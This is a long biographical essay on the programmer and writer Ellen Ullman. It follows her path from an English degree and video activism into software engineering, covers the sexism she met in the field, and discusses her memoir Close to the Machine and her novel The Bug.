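# Ellen Ullman: from English major to software engineer and author

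## How did an English graduate come to write software?

Ellen Ullman (born 1949) is an American writer who spent about twenty years as a programmer and software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area. She had no formal training in computing. Since 1994 she has published essays, two memoirs and two novels, most of them about software and the people who make it. In a New York Times opinion piece, Ullman (2013) called herself "an ordinary computer programmer" and compared her work to the alto part in a chorus. Unusually for such a programmer, she described the work from the inside for readers who had never done it. In *Women's Lives in Code*, the historian Thomas Haigh chose her 1997 memoir *Close to the Machine* as one of two vivid depictions of programming work, the other being a television drama. J. D. Biersdorfer, in a New York Times review reproduced on City Lights' page for *Life in Code*,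 remarked on her combination of several computer languages and an Ivy League degree in English.

### *Macbeth* and BASIC

Ullman grew up in Queens, New York, and earned an English degree from Cornell University in 1971. "I never had any thought of becoming a computer programmer," she said in Ullman and Evans's *Women were here first*, a 2018 public conversation with the writer Claire L. Evans. Her honors thesis tried to unravel the time sequence of *Macbeth*, and in Ullman and Davidow's *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (2017), a discussion on the early online community the WELL, she credited it with giving her the courage to write BASIC.

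BASIC is a programming language for beginners that John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz developed with a few students at Dartmouth College, where it went live on 1 May 1964. Vee, in *BASIC FTBALL and Computer Programming for All*, calls BASIC, together with Dartmouth's system for sharing one computer among many users, perhaps the earliest successful attempt at programming for everybody. The commands were ordinary English words, such as HELLO where other systems used LOGON. An early BASIC program is a list of numbered lines. In a sample that De Programmatica Ipsum reprints, line 100 prints column headings, line 110 reads three numbers, and the rest computes their greatest common divisor.

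The computer runs the lines in numerical order, except where a line such as GOTO 300 sends it elsewhere. After enough of these jumps, the order of the lines on the page is a poor guide to the order in which they run. Programmers call the result spaghetti code, and Ullman mentioned BASIC's reputation for it in the same sentence as the thesis. Her point was presumably that someone who had already worked out what happens when in a difficult text had some reason to think she could do the same with a program. But she made the remark in passing, to Pamela McCorduck, another literature graduate who had found her way into computing, so it is limited evidence.

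### The Portapak and the bulk tank

In 1970, while still a student, Ullman moved into a barely heated farmhouse outside Ithaca with a group of near-strangers. A family of dairy farmers lived half a mile away. Ullman gives them the pseudonym "the Richards" in a chapter of her 2017 memoir *Life in Code* that The New Republic excerpted. Their farmhouse had burned down, and the couple, their ten-year-old son and Mr. Richard's dying mother were living in a converted outbuilding. The students picked up shopping for them, helped with the barn's yearly cleaning and brought in the hay. Ullman clogged the hay rake, and Mr. Richard had to hack it clear with a machete. She then took a cheap studio in town and lost touch with the family.

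The next time she saw the family, she was carrying video equipment. Philip Mallory Jones, a graduate student at Cornell, had started the Ithaca Video Project, whose members wanted a Portapak, Sony's video recorder and the first that one person could carry and operate. The New York State Council on the Arts gave them $10,000. They spent $1,500 of it on the Portapak and rather more on an editing deck. Until then, the equipment for making video had cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so broadcasters and large advertisers decided what appeared on television screens. Groups all over the country were buying the recorders for the same reason. *The Revolution Will Be Videotaped*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, describes how portable video moved out of the studio in the late 1960s and into art galleries, psychiatric hospitals and the streets.

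The Ithaca group filmed an addict injecting heroin and showed the tape around town, hoping to strip the drug of its glamour. Another tape, about the Onondaga people's fight against a road through their land, reached the New York State Assembly, which showed that a cheap video could reach people with power. Ullman also liked the equipment for its own sake. She enjoyed running cables from deck to screen and hunting for the exact spot to cut a tape, and discovered she had no fear of machines. In 1997 she told the San Francisco Chronicle about a workshop where people were making early computer animation in Fortran, a programming language, and said it was the first time she thought programming might do something interesting.

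The Richards, meanwhile, were close to losing their living. Small farms in the area sold their milk through a cooperative, which collected it in cans. The cooperative announced that it would buy only from farmers who installed a bulk tank, a large refrigerated vessel that a truck could pump out in one visit. A tank cost tens of thousands of dollars, and by Ullman's recollection a farm needed about sixty cows to fill one to a decent level. The Richards had half that number, and they could not afford a tank or a loan to buy one. Ullman grants that the tank was more efficient than cans and may have made milk cheaper, but it shut out any farm below a certain size.

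So she and a cameraman named Tod drove out to the farm one bright morning in early spring. Ullman walked around with Mrs. Richard and kept her talking. The cows came prancing out of the barn, which delighted Mrs. Richard, though she added that it was bad for the milk. Near the end, Mrs. Richard stood on a rise, chin in hand, looked over the fields and said, "Oh, sometimes it is all so ... hard." Ullman deliberately kept quiet, and Tod slowly zoomed out until the frame showed the whole farm around Mrs. Richard.

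The group had high hopes for the tape. "We would save the small dairy farm!" Ullman wrote, with some irony, earlier in the WELL discussion, Lebkowsky and Ullman's *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (2017). They showed the video wherever they could, including at a meeting of the cooperative's farmers. Few came, and those who did watched without expression and asked nothing afterward. Ullman thinks the farmers saw hippies from the college who rented the houses of failed farms and knew nothing about farming. She may well be right, but sympathy for Mrs. Richard also could not pay for a tank, and Ullman mentions no loan scheme, petition or alternative buyer behind the film. The cooperative went ahead despite the film.

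Ullman traces her skepticism about technology to this failure. From then on, she wrote on the WELL, she met each new machine with excitement but also "with a gimlet eye". In the memoir, however, she writes that she understood what had kept her wary only as she began to recall the Richards' story, and she compares the bulk tank with the government's bulk collection of records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. She therefore made the link between the failure and her skepticism partly in hindsight, more than forty years later. Her behavior in the 1970s suggests that she took a while to learn the lesson, because the next time she saw a small machine for sale, she asked the same hopeful questions again.

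### Politics, logic and a shop window

Ullman has lived in San Francisco since 1972 and moved there to become a photographer, according to a profile in The New Republic (2016). The Ithaca group continued without her, and *Ithaca Video* (Ancona, 1979) covered its fifth annual festival. In California she spent about a year in a small underground communist party. She later laughed as she described its doctrine as a collection of Marxist, Leninist and Maoist thought, and she quit after one too many self-criticism sessions. In *Close to the Machine* she joked that the party had been excellent training for a programmer because it got her used to working hundred-hour weeks without complaint.

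Studying symbolic logic after leaving probably prepared her better. She does not quite know how she ended up with a stack of books on the subject, which uses symbols and fixed rules to study reasoning. Each line of a proof must follow from earlier ones by a rule that the writer can name. Given "if P then Q" and "P", for instance, one may write down "Q". Nobody's political position affects whether the step is valid, and this appealed to her. In Lebkowsky and Ullman's discussion, she recalled wanting something abstract and clean of dogma, and spending days on proofs. Looking back, she saw the habit as accidental preparation for programming, where a person also sits alone for hours with a chain of small steps and one wrong step spoils the result.

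In 1978, Ullman was walking down Market Street when she saw a TRS-80 in the window of a Radio Shack. The TRS-80 was an early microcomputer, built around a processor on a single chip, which made it small and cheap enough for one person to own. Most computing still took place on large machines that companies and universities bought and many people shared. The New Republic's profile gives the TRS-80's memory as 4KB, enough for about four thousand characters, or a page or two of typing. Ullman knew none of this when she saw it. In *Life in Machines*, Ullman (2017) recalls thinking, "Is this anything like the Portapak?" and wondering whether it could serve social action or make art. She bought it on the spot.

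Ullman told Salon in *A woman's path to becoming a programmer* that she learned only afterward that programming existed and that she would have to learn it. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she spent many months tearing her hair out. When a decent program finally ran, she sat back and marveled at it "as if I'd just mined a ruby", a line she also gave to Literary Hub. She wanted to repeat the experience, and she needed an income.

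### Why anyone hired her

Ullman found a job easily because businesses were adopting computers faster than they could find people to program them, and employers required little expertise. "I knew what a compiler was. I got hired," she told The New Republic. (A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out.) At her first job she worked with an art history major, a PhD in classics, a former Sufi dancer and a Frenchman who smoked Gauloises in the machine room.

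Evans suggested in their conversation that outsiders can get into a new industry because it does not yet have settled authorities or educational requirements. Louis Proyect, who also started out in business programming, similarly recalled a time when a college degree was all a programmer needed, in a message that Farmelant (2017) quoted in *Ellen Ullman's New Book Tackles Tech's Woman Problem*. These recollections come from people who got jobs, and applicants whom employers turned away would tell other stories.

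The opening for programmers without computing degrees did not last, and Ullman got in a few years before the graduates. She told Salon that in the early to mid-1980s her new colleagues began to arrive with degrees in computer science and engineering, that most of them were young men, and that the whole tone of the place changed. She linked this to computer science becoming a department of its own. Some universities had founded such departments in the 1960s, so her dates fit her workplaces better than they fit the discipline.

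### When she started

The dates in this story do not all agree, though those for the Portapak differ only slightly. In her memoir, Ullman dates the grant and the recorder to 1971, but on the WELL she dated the video work to 1972. She remembers joining the group after graduation, and the filming at the farm took place in early spring, which together point to 1972. But in the memoir only four months pass between when she last saw the Richards and the trouble over the tank, which fits 1971 better.

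Ullman told both Knowledge at Wharton and Evans that she bought the TRS-80 in 1978. Her publisher's biography at Macmillan and the introduction to the WELL discussion both date her first program to the same year. The purchase has also been dated to 1979 on the basis of *Life in Machines*. That text, however, mentions only "a 1978-era microcomputer", which dates the model but not the purchase.

In her 2013 opinion piece, Ullman gives a third version, that she "broke into the ranks of computing in the early 1980s". Bernstein (2013), in *Ullman on Programming*, quotes the same words, so the date is not a copying error. Yet KQED says she was working as a programmer in the late 1970s, and other accounts put her first real job in 1979. She probably bought the machine and began programming in 1978, got her first job around 1979, and was thinking in 2013 of the years when she reached more technical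 positions. If the "many months" of struggle are accurate, the first program she was proud of may have run as late as 1979. Nearly all of this evidence, very likely including the biographical notes, comes from Ullman's own memory, so the repetition of 1978 across sources is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### How much the degree explains

Ullman's English degree played only a small part in this. The question she asked at the shop window came from her experience with the Portapak, not from her studies. The degree did not set her apart once she was hired, because her colleagues included a classicist and an art historian. At most, her Shakespeare thesis gave her some nerve when she faced her first program listings, and a degree of any kind may have helped with employers.

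Money explains a good deal more. Ullman told Salon that programming was for her "a way to make money" and that she never expected to do it for twenty years. Her adoptive parents had nothing to do with technology, but her adoptive father's relatives included computer scientists and mathematicians, and she has credited them with her choice of a profession for which, she wrote, she lacked "native talent". Their influence is hard to reconcile with her buying the TRS-80 on a whim, unless they had simply made computing seem like something a person in her family might do. That would help explain why she stuck with the machine through months of failure, as would the logic proofs.

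Ullman does not treat programming as a continuation of literary study. She told Evans, who had hoped to hear otherwise, that coding had not influenced her writing. She said the two came from different parts of her brain, and she thought the writing came from the deeper one.

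## What did she build in twenty years as a programmer?

Ullman's first employer promoted her quickly and then kept trying to move her out of programming. In Salon's *Elegance and Entropy*, a 1997 interview, she recalled being a product manager "for a minute" before she insisted on going back to code. She then took charge of designing a new system, and the company tried to make her a manager again. At some point she also worked in technical customer service. In NPR's *Navigating Silicon Valley As A 'Woman Programmer'* (2013), she recommended that route to other women because people who do the job see how systems fail and what customers can't understand.

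Accounts of what she programmed in those first jobs give little detail. According to TasteDive's *People like Ellen Ullman*, an unsourced biography on a recommendation website, she started in 1978 with electronic data interchange and graphical interfaces. Electronic data interchange lets one company's computer send an order or invoice straight to another's in an agreed format, so nobody has to retype a paper form. Ullman later explained programming by asking people to try to think of everything they know about an invoice, then tell an alien how to prepare one. But most business software handles invoices, so the example doesn't confirm the biography.

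The year has better support. In *sliced off by the cutting edge*, an excerpt from *Close to the Machine*, Ullman (1997) also dated her first programming job to 1978, a year earlier than some later accounts, and she wrote this much closer to the event. But in the same sentence she said she had learned to program in 1971, which is hard to reconcile with her months of struggle over a TRS-80 seven years later.

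According to The New Republic's *Hacking Technology's Boys' Club* (2016), Ullman built graphical interfaces for UNIX, an operating system common on engineers' workstations, before Microsoft Windows. A graphical interface gives people windows and buttons in place of typed commands. No standard set of these parts existed yet, so each team had to invent its own. The designer also had to imagine every foolish thing a user might do and prevent it, so that the system would keep working even if a cat walked across the keyboard.

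In Macmillan's *Outside of Time* (1994), the opening chapter of her 2017 memoir, Ullman describes how one such design came about. She and a colleague were briefing a new hire and had covered two whiteboards with boxes and arrows when he became agitated. He said he couldn't do it by talking and asked them to send email, so the three of them designed the interface that way. In Literary Hub's *Ellen Ullman*, she added that he sat only ten feet from her. By her account, corporations across North America and Europe were still using the result when she wrote the essay. She doesn't name the product.

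### The interface library

The work she describes most fully is a device-independent interface library, which she wrote as the first engineer at a startup. Screens came from many manufacturers, and different models used different codes for basic operations such as clearing the display or moving the cursor, so a program that worked on one maker's screen could produce gibberish on another's.

Ullman doesn't explain her design, but libraries of this kind usually have two layers. A program calls a general routine, such as "put this text at row 5, column 10", and a separate piece of code for each model of screen turns that request into commands the model accepts. Ten programs and eight kinds of screen could need eighty pieces of display code without a library but only eight with one, and a ninth kind of screen would add one piece instead of ten. The library's direct users were therefore other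 programmers.

She worked on it for two years in a large room with two other engineers and three UNIX workstations made by Sun. Apart from the odd grunt, nobody spoke. Now and then she pounded her keyboard with her fists, setting off a barrage of beeps, and her colleagues might look up but said nothing. Once a week she told her boss that she was on schedule, and he said, "Good, good, see you next week." She says she talked to no one for those two years, a slight exaggeration given these meetings. One day, sitting alone among monitors from various manufacturers, she told them, "Speak to me." She explains the quiet by saying that a programmer holds a great many details in mind at once, and an interruption makes her lose some of them and leave a bug.

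The startup paid partly in stock. Ullman had signed an agreement that anyone who left within five years would have to return the stock, and on her last day the financial officer gave her a check that bought back most of hers. She got drunk at her farewell party. Ullman bought a red car, while the engineers who had stayed became, in her words, "very, very wealthy" when the company went public five years later.

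She would have kept the stock if she had stayed three more years, although the public offering came two years after that. She doesn't give the amount of the check, the number of shares or their eventual price, so the cost of leaving is unknown. The company bought back most of her shares, and the rest may have paid for the car.

Ullman (1996) told the same story in *Out of time*, a magazine reprint of the original essay, but without the agreement or the check, so a reader could easily think she had left a fortune behind without knowing it. In the 2017 version, she clearly knew what she would lose by leaving. She also softened her portrait of her boss. In 1996 he was a heavy-set, bearded man who looked like "everyone's stereotype of a nerd" and almost exactly like her previous boss. In 2017 he was genial, she liked him, and he kept his own anxieties about the startup to himself. He wore khaki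 pants and checked shirts in both versions. Her memory is the only source for the agreement, but startups commonly reserve the right to buy back shares from people who leave early, so there is little reason to doubt it.

Neither version names the company. It was very probably Sybase, which made relational database software. A relational database stores information in tables linked by shared values, such as a customer number that appears in both a list of addresses and a list of orders. The New Republic calls Ullman the first engineering hire at a "nascent Sybase", and Ullman's *Life in Machines* includes a photograph of early Sybase employees dated 1986. Sybase began in 1984 and went public in 1991, which fits two years of work followed by five more before the offering. The match isn't perfect, because The New Republic says she wrote software to manage databases there and doesn't mention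 screens, and Haigh notes in *Women's Lives in Code* that she received windfalls from stock options at two startups.

### Close to the machine

At one company, Ullman shared an office with a man she calls Frank, who hated her because she had won the coin toss for the desk by the window and because she was "closer to the machine." Programmers use that phrase for code that deals with the hardware or with other code. In Literary Hub, Ullman described code as orbiting the kernel, the guarded center of an operating system such as UNIX. The most prestigious code runs in the kernel itself. Farther out are the utilities that other programs rely on, and at the edge are applications, the programs that ordinary people use.

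Programmers call the inner code "low-level" and the outer code "high-level", and they respect low-level code more. Ullman ranks microcode as the most esteemed, because only a processor reads it. Next comes assembler, a list of instructions to the processor that a trained person can follow. She considered the languages C and C++ "sort of high", but programmers treated them as low, so people who wrote in them could still call themselves software engineers. In 1996 Ullman wrote that a software engineer made about thirty thousand dollars a year more than a programmer, plus a possible fortune in stock. By 2017 she had reduced the figure to "thousands of dollars".

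Some of this respect had sound technical reasons. A mistake in the kernel can crash every program on the machine, while one in an application usually affects only that application. Ullman says little about this and stresses freedom instead. Someone whose code serves only machines and other programmers can work at midnight, barefoot, with years between deadlines, and can ignore what an accounts department wants. Frank, who was nearly forty and had a pregnant wife, had drifted away from such work to a tool that let office workers query a database. He resented it, did the job badly, and ended up in sales support. His colleagues said "Frank is now in sales" as if he had died, though he earned more there, but he got no more stock options.

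Ullman moved toward lower-level programming, as Frank wanted to do. She told Salon in 2018 that the work got complicated as she took up C and came closer to the kernel, because she had no computer science degree and had to learn on the job. She kept the manual for UNIX Release 3.0, issued in June 1980, as a souvenir of when people first called her a software engineer. She also noticed fewer women as she moved into more technical settings. Women filled a conference of trainers and technical writers, but at a meeting of chip designers she saw only a few young Chinese women, sitting alone. These are one person's impressions from a handful of events, and she made no head count.

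### Clients

Ullman gave several explanations for leaving full-time engineering to become a consultant. She told Salon that she didn't want to manage programmers. When a senior engineer asked her why she had left, she blamed an engineering culture that she found "very teen-age boy puerile". In the 1996 version of that conversation, she first muttered something about being a middle-aged woman. The 2017 version changed this to "feeling out of place".

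Some of her consulting was still low-level technical work. One client was a research group at a UNIX workstation manufacturer, where a chain of Japanese agencies paid for the work. On another project, a team was rebuilding a UNIX product for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses. The Windows programmers quickly produced thousands of lines of code, using tools that wrote much of it for them. When the program didn't work properly, they didn't know what to do, and the UNIX programmers had to read slowly through the code and repair it. Ullman, who was a UNIX programmer herself and so not a neutral judge, told this story in Salon's *The dumbing-down of programming* as evidence against such tools.

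The system she describes at length in *Close to the Machine* was an application, a kind of software that programmers looked down on. A department of health wanted a single database about people with AIDS that various agencies could share. Arnow explained in *Technophilia and Its Discontents*, a 2000 interview, that it would spare patients from filling out the same forms at every office. Problems arose when people asked whether to link it to other records about the same patients. Comparing it with welfare files, for instance, might expose someone who was receiving services without being entitled to them. Ullman recalled that the project also raised the questions of who owned the data and whether it belonged to the federal government.

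Journalists have called the AIDS system a web service or a web portal, but Ullman's account contradicts them. When she decided to leave the project, she invited a younger consultant to bid for it. The consultant arrived with eight "Internet heavy-hitters" and proposed an intranet, a private network that uses web browsers and servers. The consultant called Ullman's system "an old-style enterprise system". Ullman objected that the tools were unproven and would clog the network, while thinking that she had never written or even seen an intranet program. If the AIDS system ever became a website, someone else probably did the work.

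Haigh points out that most developers of the period built custom database applications of this kind for banks, small businesses and non-profits, while writers paid attention to commercial packages and operating systems. In the last job in the memoir, by contrast, a venture capitalist asked Ullman to help salvage something from an already failing startup, and the programmers became almost merry because the deadline was impossible. Ullman is again the only source on her clients in this period.

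### Islands of knowledge

By 1997 Ullman had taught herself six higher-level programming languages, three assemblers, seventeen scripting languages and eight operating environments, among other things. She didn't think this unusual. Each new system made much of her earlier knowledge useless, and a senior programmer who knew IBM mainframes well might be unable to log on to a UNIX machine. She learned whatever a job required and was left, she wrote, with "islands of knowledge separated by darkness". When she confessed this to a postdoctoral computer scientist at Berkeley, he said he felt that way all the time.

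A project usually started well. In a passage from *Close to the Machine* that appears in The Marginalian's piece of the same name, Ullman compares a new design to a crystal. As the programmer writes the code line by line, she finds gaps that nobody noticed in the written plans. She takes a question to the analysts, who ask the users, who ask their managers, and the answer comes back with a list of rare cases. Each case needs its own code, and after enough of them the crystal becomes a jumble.

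Ullman also had to fix bugs, which she distinguished from design flaws. A bug was something the programmer was supposed to do but didn't, while a design flaw was something she had never thought about. Ullman removed bugs one by one, and some of the answers came to her in the shower. She thought anyone who wanted to stay in the profession had to enjoy hunting for bugs, because programs would keep failing however experienced the programmer became.

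Much of the code was also old. Ullman told Salon that programs gather changes for ten or fifteen years until no one person understands them. An executive at what appears to have been Visa admitted to her that only three programmers understood the company's core transaction system, and asked her not to tell anyone. Early in her career, an older programmer offered to train her as his successor on a system from the 1950s, so that she might one day be the last person alive who knew its language, but she declined. She tried to leave clear comments in her own programs for whoever came next, although in her experience all programmers hated the person who came before them.

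### "All you girls"

Ullman worked for a company of about sixty people where three women held technical jobs. Her boss there told her, "I hate to hire all you girls, but you're all so damn smart." He also taught her relational database theory and operating systems, and she decided to put up with him. In one meeting she leaned to the side and said she was letting his nonsense go over her shoulder. According to the Kirkus review of *Life in Code*, another early boss wanted to hire her mainly to inflict a woman on a manager named Peterson. That boss then lost his own position, ended up in Peterson's, and had to supervise her himself.

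A client stroked Ullman's back while she sat at his system. She told NPR that she thought of planting "a small software bomb" in it but cared more about making systems that worked. At lunch one day, six engineers were calculating how fast they could eliminate an inherited disease, moving cheerfully from an education campaign to killing every carrier. When Ullman said that the Nazis had done that, one of them replied that this was how he knew she was not "a real techie". In Knowledge at Wharton's *A Life in Code*, she said that the men were rough on one another too, but that their roughness with her had "an almost vicious edge".

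She was just as definite that men had taught her much of what she knew. She would find out who was smart and willing to help, and then ask them. This was easier in her first job, where, she told the audience at her event with Evans, having other women around let her make mistakes casually. On a later research project she was the only woman, and people ridiculed her errors. That must have been especially hard for a self-taught programmer, who had to show her ignorance to learn.

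Haigh found surprisingly little about sexism in *Close to the Machine*. Ullman told the stories of the client and the boss in 2013, in a newspaper piece whose editors wanted personal experience, so hindsight may have shaped her accounts. But the story of the lunch was already in the 1996 text.

She also turned down a job offer from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at a party full of young men drinking beer, according to WBEZ's *Forty Years of Coding In a Man's World*. This short podcast description doesn't give a date or job title for the offer. Google was founded in 1998, so the offer probably came near the end of her programming career.

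### Was she a pioneer?

Kirkus Reviews' *Ellen Ullman* calls her a pioneer both as a programmer and as a rare woman in the field, and Bookforum's *The Present as Seen Through the Eyes of a Silicon Valley Pioneer* uses the word in its title. Ullman kept to "ordinary," the word from her 2013 opinion piece, and told Knowledge at Wharton that she was "no pioneer" on the technical side.

The record supports Ullman. The Kirkus review of *Life in Code* makes the most specific opposing claim, that she worked on "one of the graphical forerunners to Windows". Her interfaces came before Windows was a standard, but nothing suggests that Microsoft learned from them. She was also not among the first women in programming, since women had programmed ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, in the 1940s. Haigh, who admires her, says that she did not start a famous company or invent a technology.

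"Ordinary" understates her career a little. Few programmers are the first engineer at a company that succeeds, as she was, and even fewer spend five years, as she did, writing only new systems that have no users yet. She called it "programming heaven".

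## How did she become a writer, and what did she write?

In 1994 James Brook telephoned Ullman about *Resisting the Virtual Life*, an essay collection he was co-editing for City Lights, the San Francisco publisher and bookshop. Nancy Peters, an editor there, had suggested her. The next night Ullman was in her study trying to decipher some code when she remembered the call. She opened a Word document and typed, "People imagine that programming is logical, a process like fixing a clock." She went on to write that it was more like a fever, or like being on a train and never able to get off. This became the opening of her essay "Out of Time", and she told Literary Hub that the first section survives almost word for word. She also said that becoming a writer on computing "came as a shock".

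She had written before, however. In Salon's *Bugged out* (2003), an interview with Scott Rosenberg, she said that she had sent out "competently ordinary short stories" in the mid-1980s and got rejections, some of them nice. She also had a novel of more than 760 pages in a drawer, which three or four people had read "to their detriment". None of it was about programming. She wrote to get away from her job, and in those years she thought nobody outside was curious about what went on in a back room with the general ledgers, but by 1994 people were curious and Brook had asked her to write about it.

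City Lights published the anthology in 1995, and *Harper's Magazine* published the essay for a national readership that June as "Getting Close to the Machine". A second personal essay, about courtship by email, appeared in the 1996 anthology *Wired Women*. In it she remembered a boy next door in Queens whose ham radio used to break into her family's television signal. She was also recording commentaries for NPR's *All Things Considered*, three of which became short sections of *Close to the Machine*, a book of ten autobiographical pieces that City Lights published in 1997. Salon ran an excerpt, and in *"The Bug"'s life*, Rosenberg (2003) counted any part he had played in finding her a wider audience among his proudest achievements as Salon's technology editor.

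### *Close to the Machine*

The best-known books about programmers and engineers at that time, such as Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine* and Steven Levy's *Hackers*, were by journalists who observed obsessive people at work. Ullman wrote about such people as one of them. In a scene that Bookforum quotes, she and her colleagues have been working far into the night on junk food and fear. One of them has seen her asleep on the floor, drooling. Danny has stripped to his underwear in the heat of the machine room. She has noticed Joel's dandruff and the cat fur on his clothes, and is sure he has noticed her sticky hair. None of this matters any more, she writes, because they know each other in "one way and one way only: the code."

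Ullman describes her own hair and conscience as closely as she describes other programmers. A visiting reporter could have recorded their underwear and dandruff, but could only have guessed that they were past caring. In a passage in The Marginalian, she recounts how second thoughts about a system dissolve into "a junky Nike-mind: Just do it." When users come back to discuss changes, the programmer can answer their words by running a program that works. Many critics have accused programmers of thinking this way, but Ullman admits to it and makes it sound like fun.

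In 2021, Haigh wrote in *Women's Lives in Code* that he had still found no memoir by another programmer as compelling as Ullman's. He particularly admired how she ties her work to the rest of her life. For example, her father had left her a share in a small office building near Wall Street, and her work in computing was helping to empty it. When she and her sister went to see the struggling tenants, one said he couldn't pay the rent because of "the modems", meaning that senior financiers had started working from the suburbs.

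Haigh first read the book as a graduate student who supported himself by building the same kind of database systems, and he calls it a faithful description of his own experience. That background makes him a good judge of how accurately it describes the work, though not a detached one. He is less sure about Brian, the young cryptographer with whom Ullman has an affair in the book, and hopes for both their sakes that he is a composite or an invention. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his early work on virtual reality, wrote the foreword to a later edition. He recalled being amazed to find "a computer nerd who could write", and he called the book a bridge between the world at large and "the empire of nerds". The magazine Salon, which had excerpted the book, gave it a Salon Book Award.

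Gant reports in *The complete Metro/Ellen Ullman interview* (2003) that Ullman's main regret about the memoir was that it had no sustained story from beginning to end. She set out to test whether she could write one.

### The fault she never found

The story, she told Gant, came from a bug in code she had written at Sybase in the mid-1980s. She worked on the front end, the part of the database product that people saw on their screens. Every so often, the whole front end crashed unpredictably. Nobody could reproduce the circumstances, so she had almost nothing to examine. This went on for about a year. The rest of her work was on schedule, and this was the only top-priority bug on her list that she couldn't fix. She felt insane over it, but her old boss later told her that he had known about some bug and hadn't worried.

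After *Close to the Machine*, she planned to collect her published essays and add a new, novella-length one about this bug. She hoped it would show people who don't write software how much of the work is debugging. The draft was too technical, and when she tried to make it personal, she found she was tired of writing about her own life. Fiction would let her rearrange events and bring in other points of view. She told Salon that essays are for explaining and fiction is for dramatizing. But she had no idea how to write a novel, and *The Bug* took her five years.

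She set the novel in 1984, partly because someone had teased her about her memoir naming a version of C++ that was out of date by publication. A historical novel couldn't become outdated in that way. The obsolete setting also made her less tempted to program. At the MacDowell Colony, an artists' retreat, she had lost whole days to writing working code for her characters, using a compiler on her laptop.

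As she wrote, she tried to remember how she had fixed the real bug, and realized that her repair could not have cured it. The crashes had just stopped. She told Salon that the cause might have been a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, but she didn't know. Sybase retired the software after eight or ten years, so nobody will find out now. She considered letting the fictional bug vanish unexplained too, but decided that readers would feel as if a murderer had got away.

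### The tester and the programmer

*The Bug* opens in 2000 at San Francisco International Airport, where Roberta Walton, now rich, waits thirty seconds at immigration while a computer searches for her file. According to The Blacklisted Journalist's *The Bug* (2003), she helped create the program running the search, and the delay takes her thoughts back to 1984.

That year Roberta has a doctorate in linguistics and no hope of an academic job, so she becomes a software tester at a startup called Telligentsia. Testers use a program until it goes wrong, then report how. On March 5 she finds that the screen can collapse when she moves the mouse, and she takes a report to the programmer responsible, Ethan Levin. Without looking up, he tells her to leave it on his desk. The bug, number UI-1017, comes and goes. It tends to appear when the company demonstrates its product to investors, and the staff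 nickname it the Jester.

Ethan had to leave graduate school and lives in fear that people will find him out. He humiliates Roberta, his tester, at a staff meeting and complains that she can't even program, so the company sends her to a class. She loves it. Ethan's girlfriend takes a lover. Kirkus Reviews' *The Bug* describes him eventually working under a blue parachute, with a purple headband over his earplugs. His one refuge is a simulated world of simple creatures that he programs at night. He and Roberta finally hunt the bug together, but he kills himself, and no one finds him for days.

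Much of this had some basis in Ullman's working life. In *Ellen Ullman, "The Bug"*, a two-week discussion on the WELL (Dyer-Bennet, Miller and Ullman, 2004), she recalled that the woman who set up testing at Sybase couldn't find experienced people, so she hired PhDs in subjects such as classics and linguistics. People who read three ancient languages were paid to find mistakes made by programmers with engineering degrees. Ethan's death also has a source. In a later part of *Ellen Ullman, "The Bug"* (Williams, Ullman and Feeney, 2004), Ullman wrote that a programmer at one of her workplaces had killed himself, and his colleagues joked about it. It stayed with her that he had been missing for nearly a week and that his manager was the person who would notice.

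In *The Bug*, a review for the website MostlyFiction, Apte (2003) thought that Roberta sounded like a stand-in for Ullman. Ullman agreed, but said that Ethan was her too and that she felt closer to him. He began as what she called a cardboard cutout of a male programmer, and improved once she remembered that she was the one who had had the bug.

### How debugging becomes drama

Very little visibly happens when someone debugs a program. Ullman (2003) got around this in *Warning. Warning. Warning. Fatal error. Stop*, an excerpt from the novel, by using section headings that count the days since Roberta's report.

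At "Days open: 0", Ethan is trying to get some other code to compile. Each time it fails, he fixes one small thing and tries again. The messages show fewer warnings each time, so even a reader who knows nothing about compilers can tell he is getting close. Then his girlfriend, Joanna, calls. He had promised to drive her to the airport. She can hear that he is compiling, and she asks whether he is leaving now or after "a one-more-compile now". The technical problem is a single undefined name. He stands up, takes his jacket, and sits down again to run a search.

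By day 32 he has declared UI-1017 fixed once, and it has come back. He decides that he must have stored the wrong version of some files, so he rebuilds the library, tests two screens, sees them work and declares the bug fixed again. Part of him knows this is superstition, and the narrator compares it to a ballplayer crossing himself before he bats. The bug is still open at the next heading, "Days open: 91".

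Ethan is now using a debugger, a tool that stops a program at a chosen line and then runs it one line at a time so the programmer can check every value along the way. The system never crashes while the debugger is running. Real bugs can behave this way because a debugger changes a program's timing and memory use. Ethan types "Step", gets a line of code, and types "Step" again. His officemates go home, and the cleaner vacuums around his lifted feet. At eleven he phones Joanna, who doesn't answer. He knows he should leave the machine and think on paper, but the debugger always responds, and by now he is "asking only the questions it could answer."

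The suspense depends on this choice more than on the bug. In another part of the WELL discussion, *Ellen Ullman, "The Bug"* (Ullman, Klopfenstein and Williams, 2004), Ullman recalled learning from theories of tragedy that the audience should feel that the bad end is still avoidable and also that every step taken to avoid it is bringing it on. Each of Ethan's steps is reasonable, and each leaves him more tired and alone. Gant, in *Go With the Flaw*, thought Ullman had made typing exciting, which filmmakers still couldn't do. Hollywood did make a serious inquiry about a film, but nothing came of it. The inquiry amazed Ullman, who thought watching programmers was like watching grass grow, or perhaps "grass grow in a stiff wind."

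### Readers on both sides

*The Bug* was a *New York Times* notable book of 2003 and a runner-up for the PEN/Hemingway award for first fiction. Corrigan (2003) praised it in *Book Review* on NPR's *Fresh Air* as a mixture of suspense novel, supernatural tale and philosophical essay.

The ending drew the most complaints. Kirkus Reviews found the conclusion "crawling". A programmer writing in Slashdot's *The Bug* enjoyed the rest of the book but wanted a much grander payoff, and a reader on the WELL felt that the story was over once he knew what had happened to Ethan. Since a trade reviewer, a programmer and a fan all had trouble with the ending, the fault is probably in the book. Ullman had promised a mystery and felt obliged to solve it, but by then many readers cared more about Ethan than about the bug.

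She had also included code samples because she thought people would find programming less mystical if they could see some. Nontechnical readers complained that they couldn't follow the samples, and programmers complained that they were too simple. Kirkus objected to "technobabble". The publisher retyped the code and introduced errors. Ullman corrected the proofs, then asked for an electronic file and corrected that too, but the publisher retyped it again with new errors. Some programmers were still grateful. Brian Kernighan, co-author of the standard book on C, sent a note that thrilled her, and another programmer wrote that his group had been hunting one bug for fifteen years.

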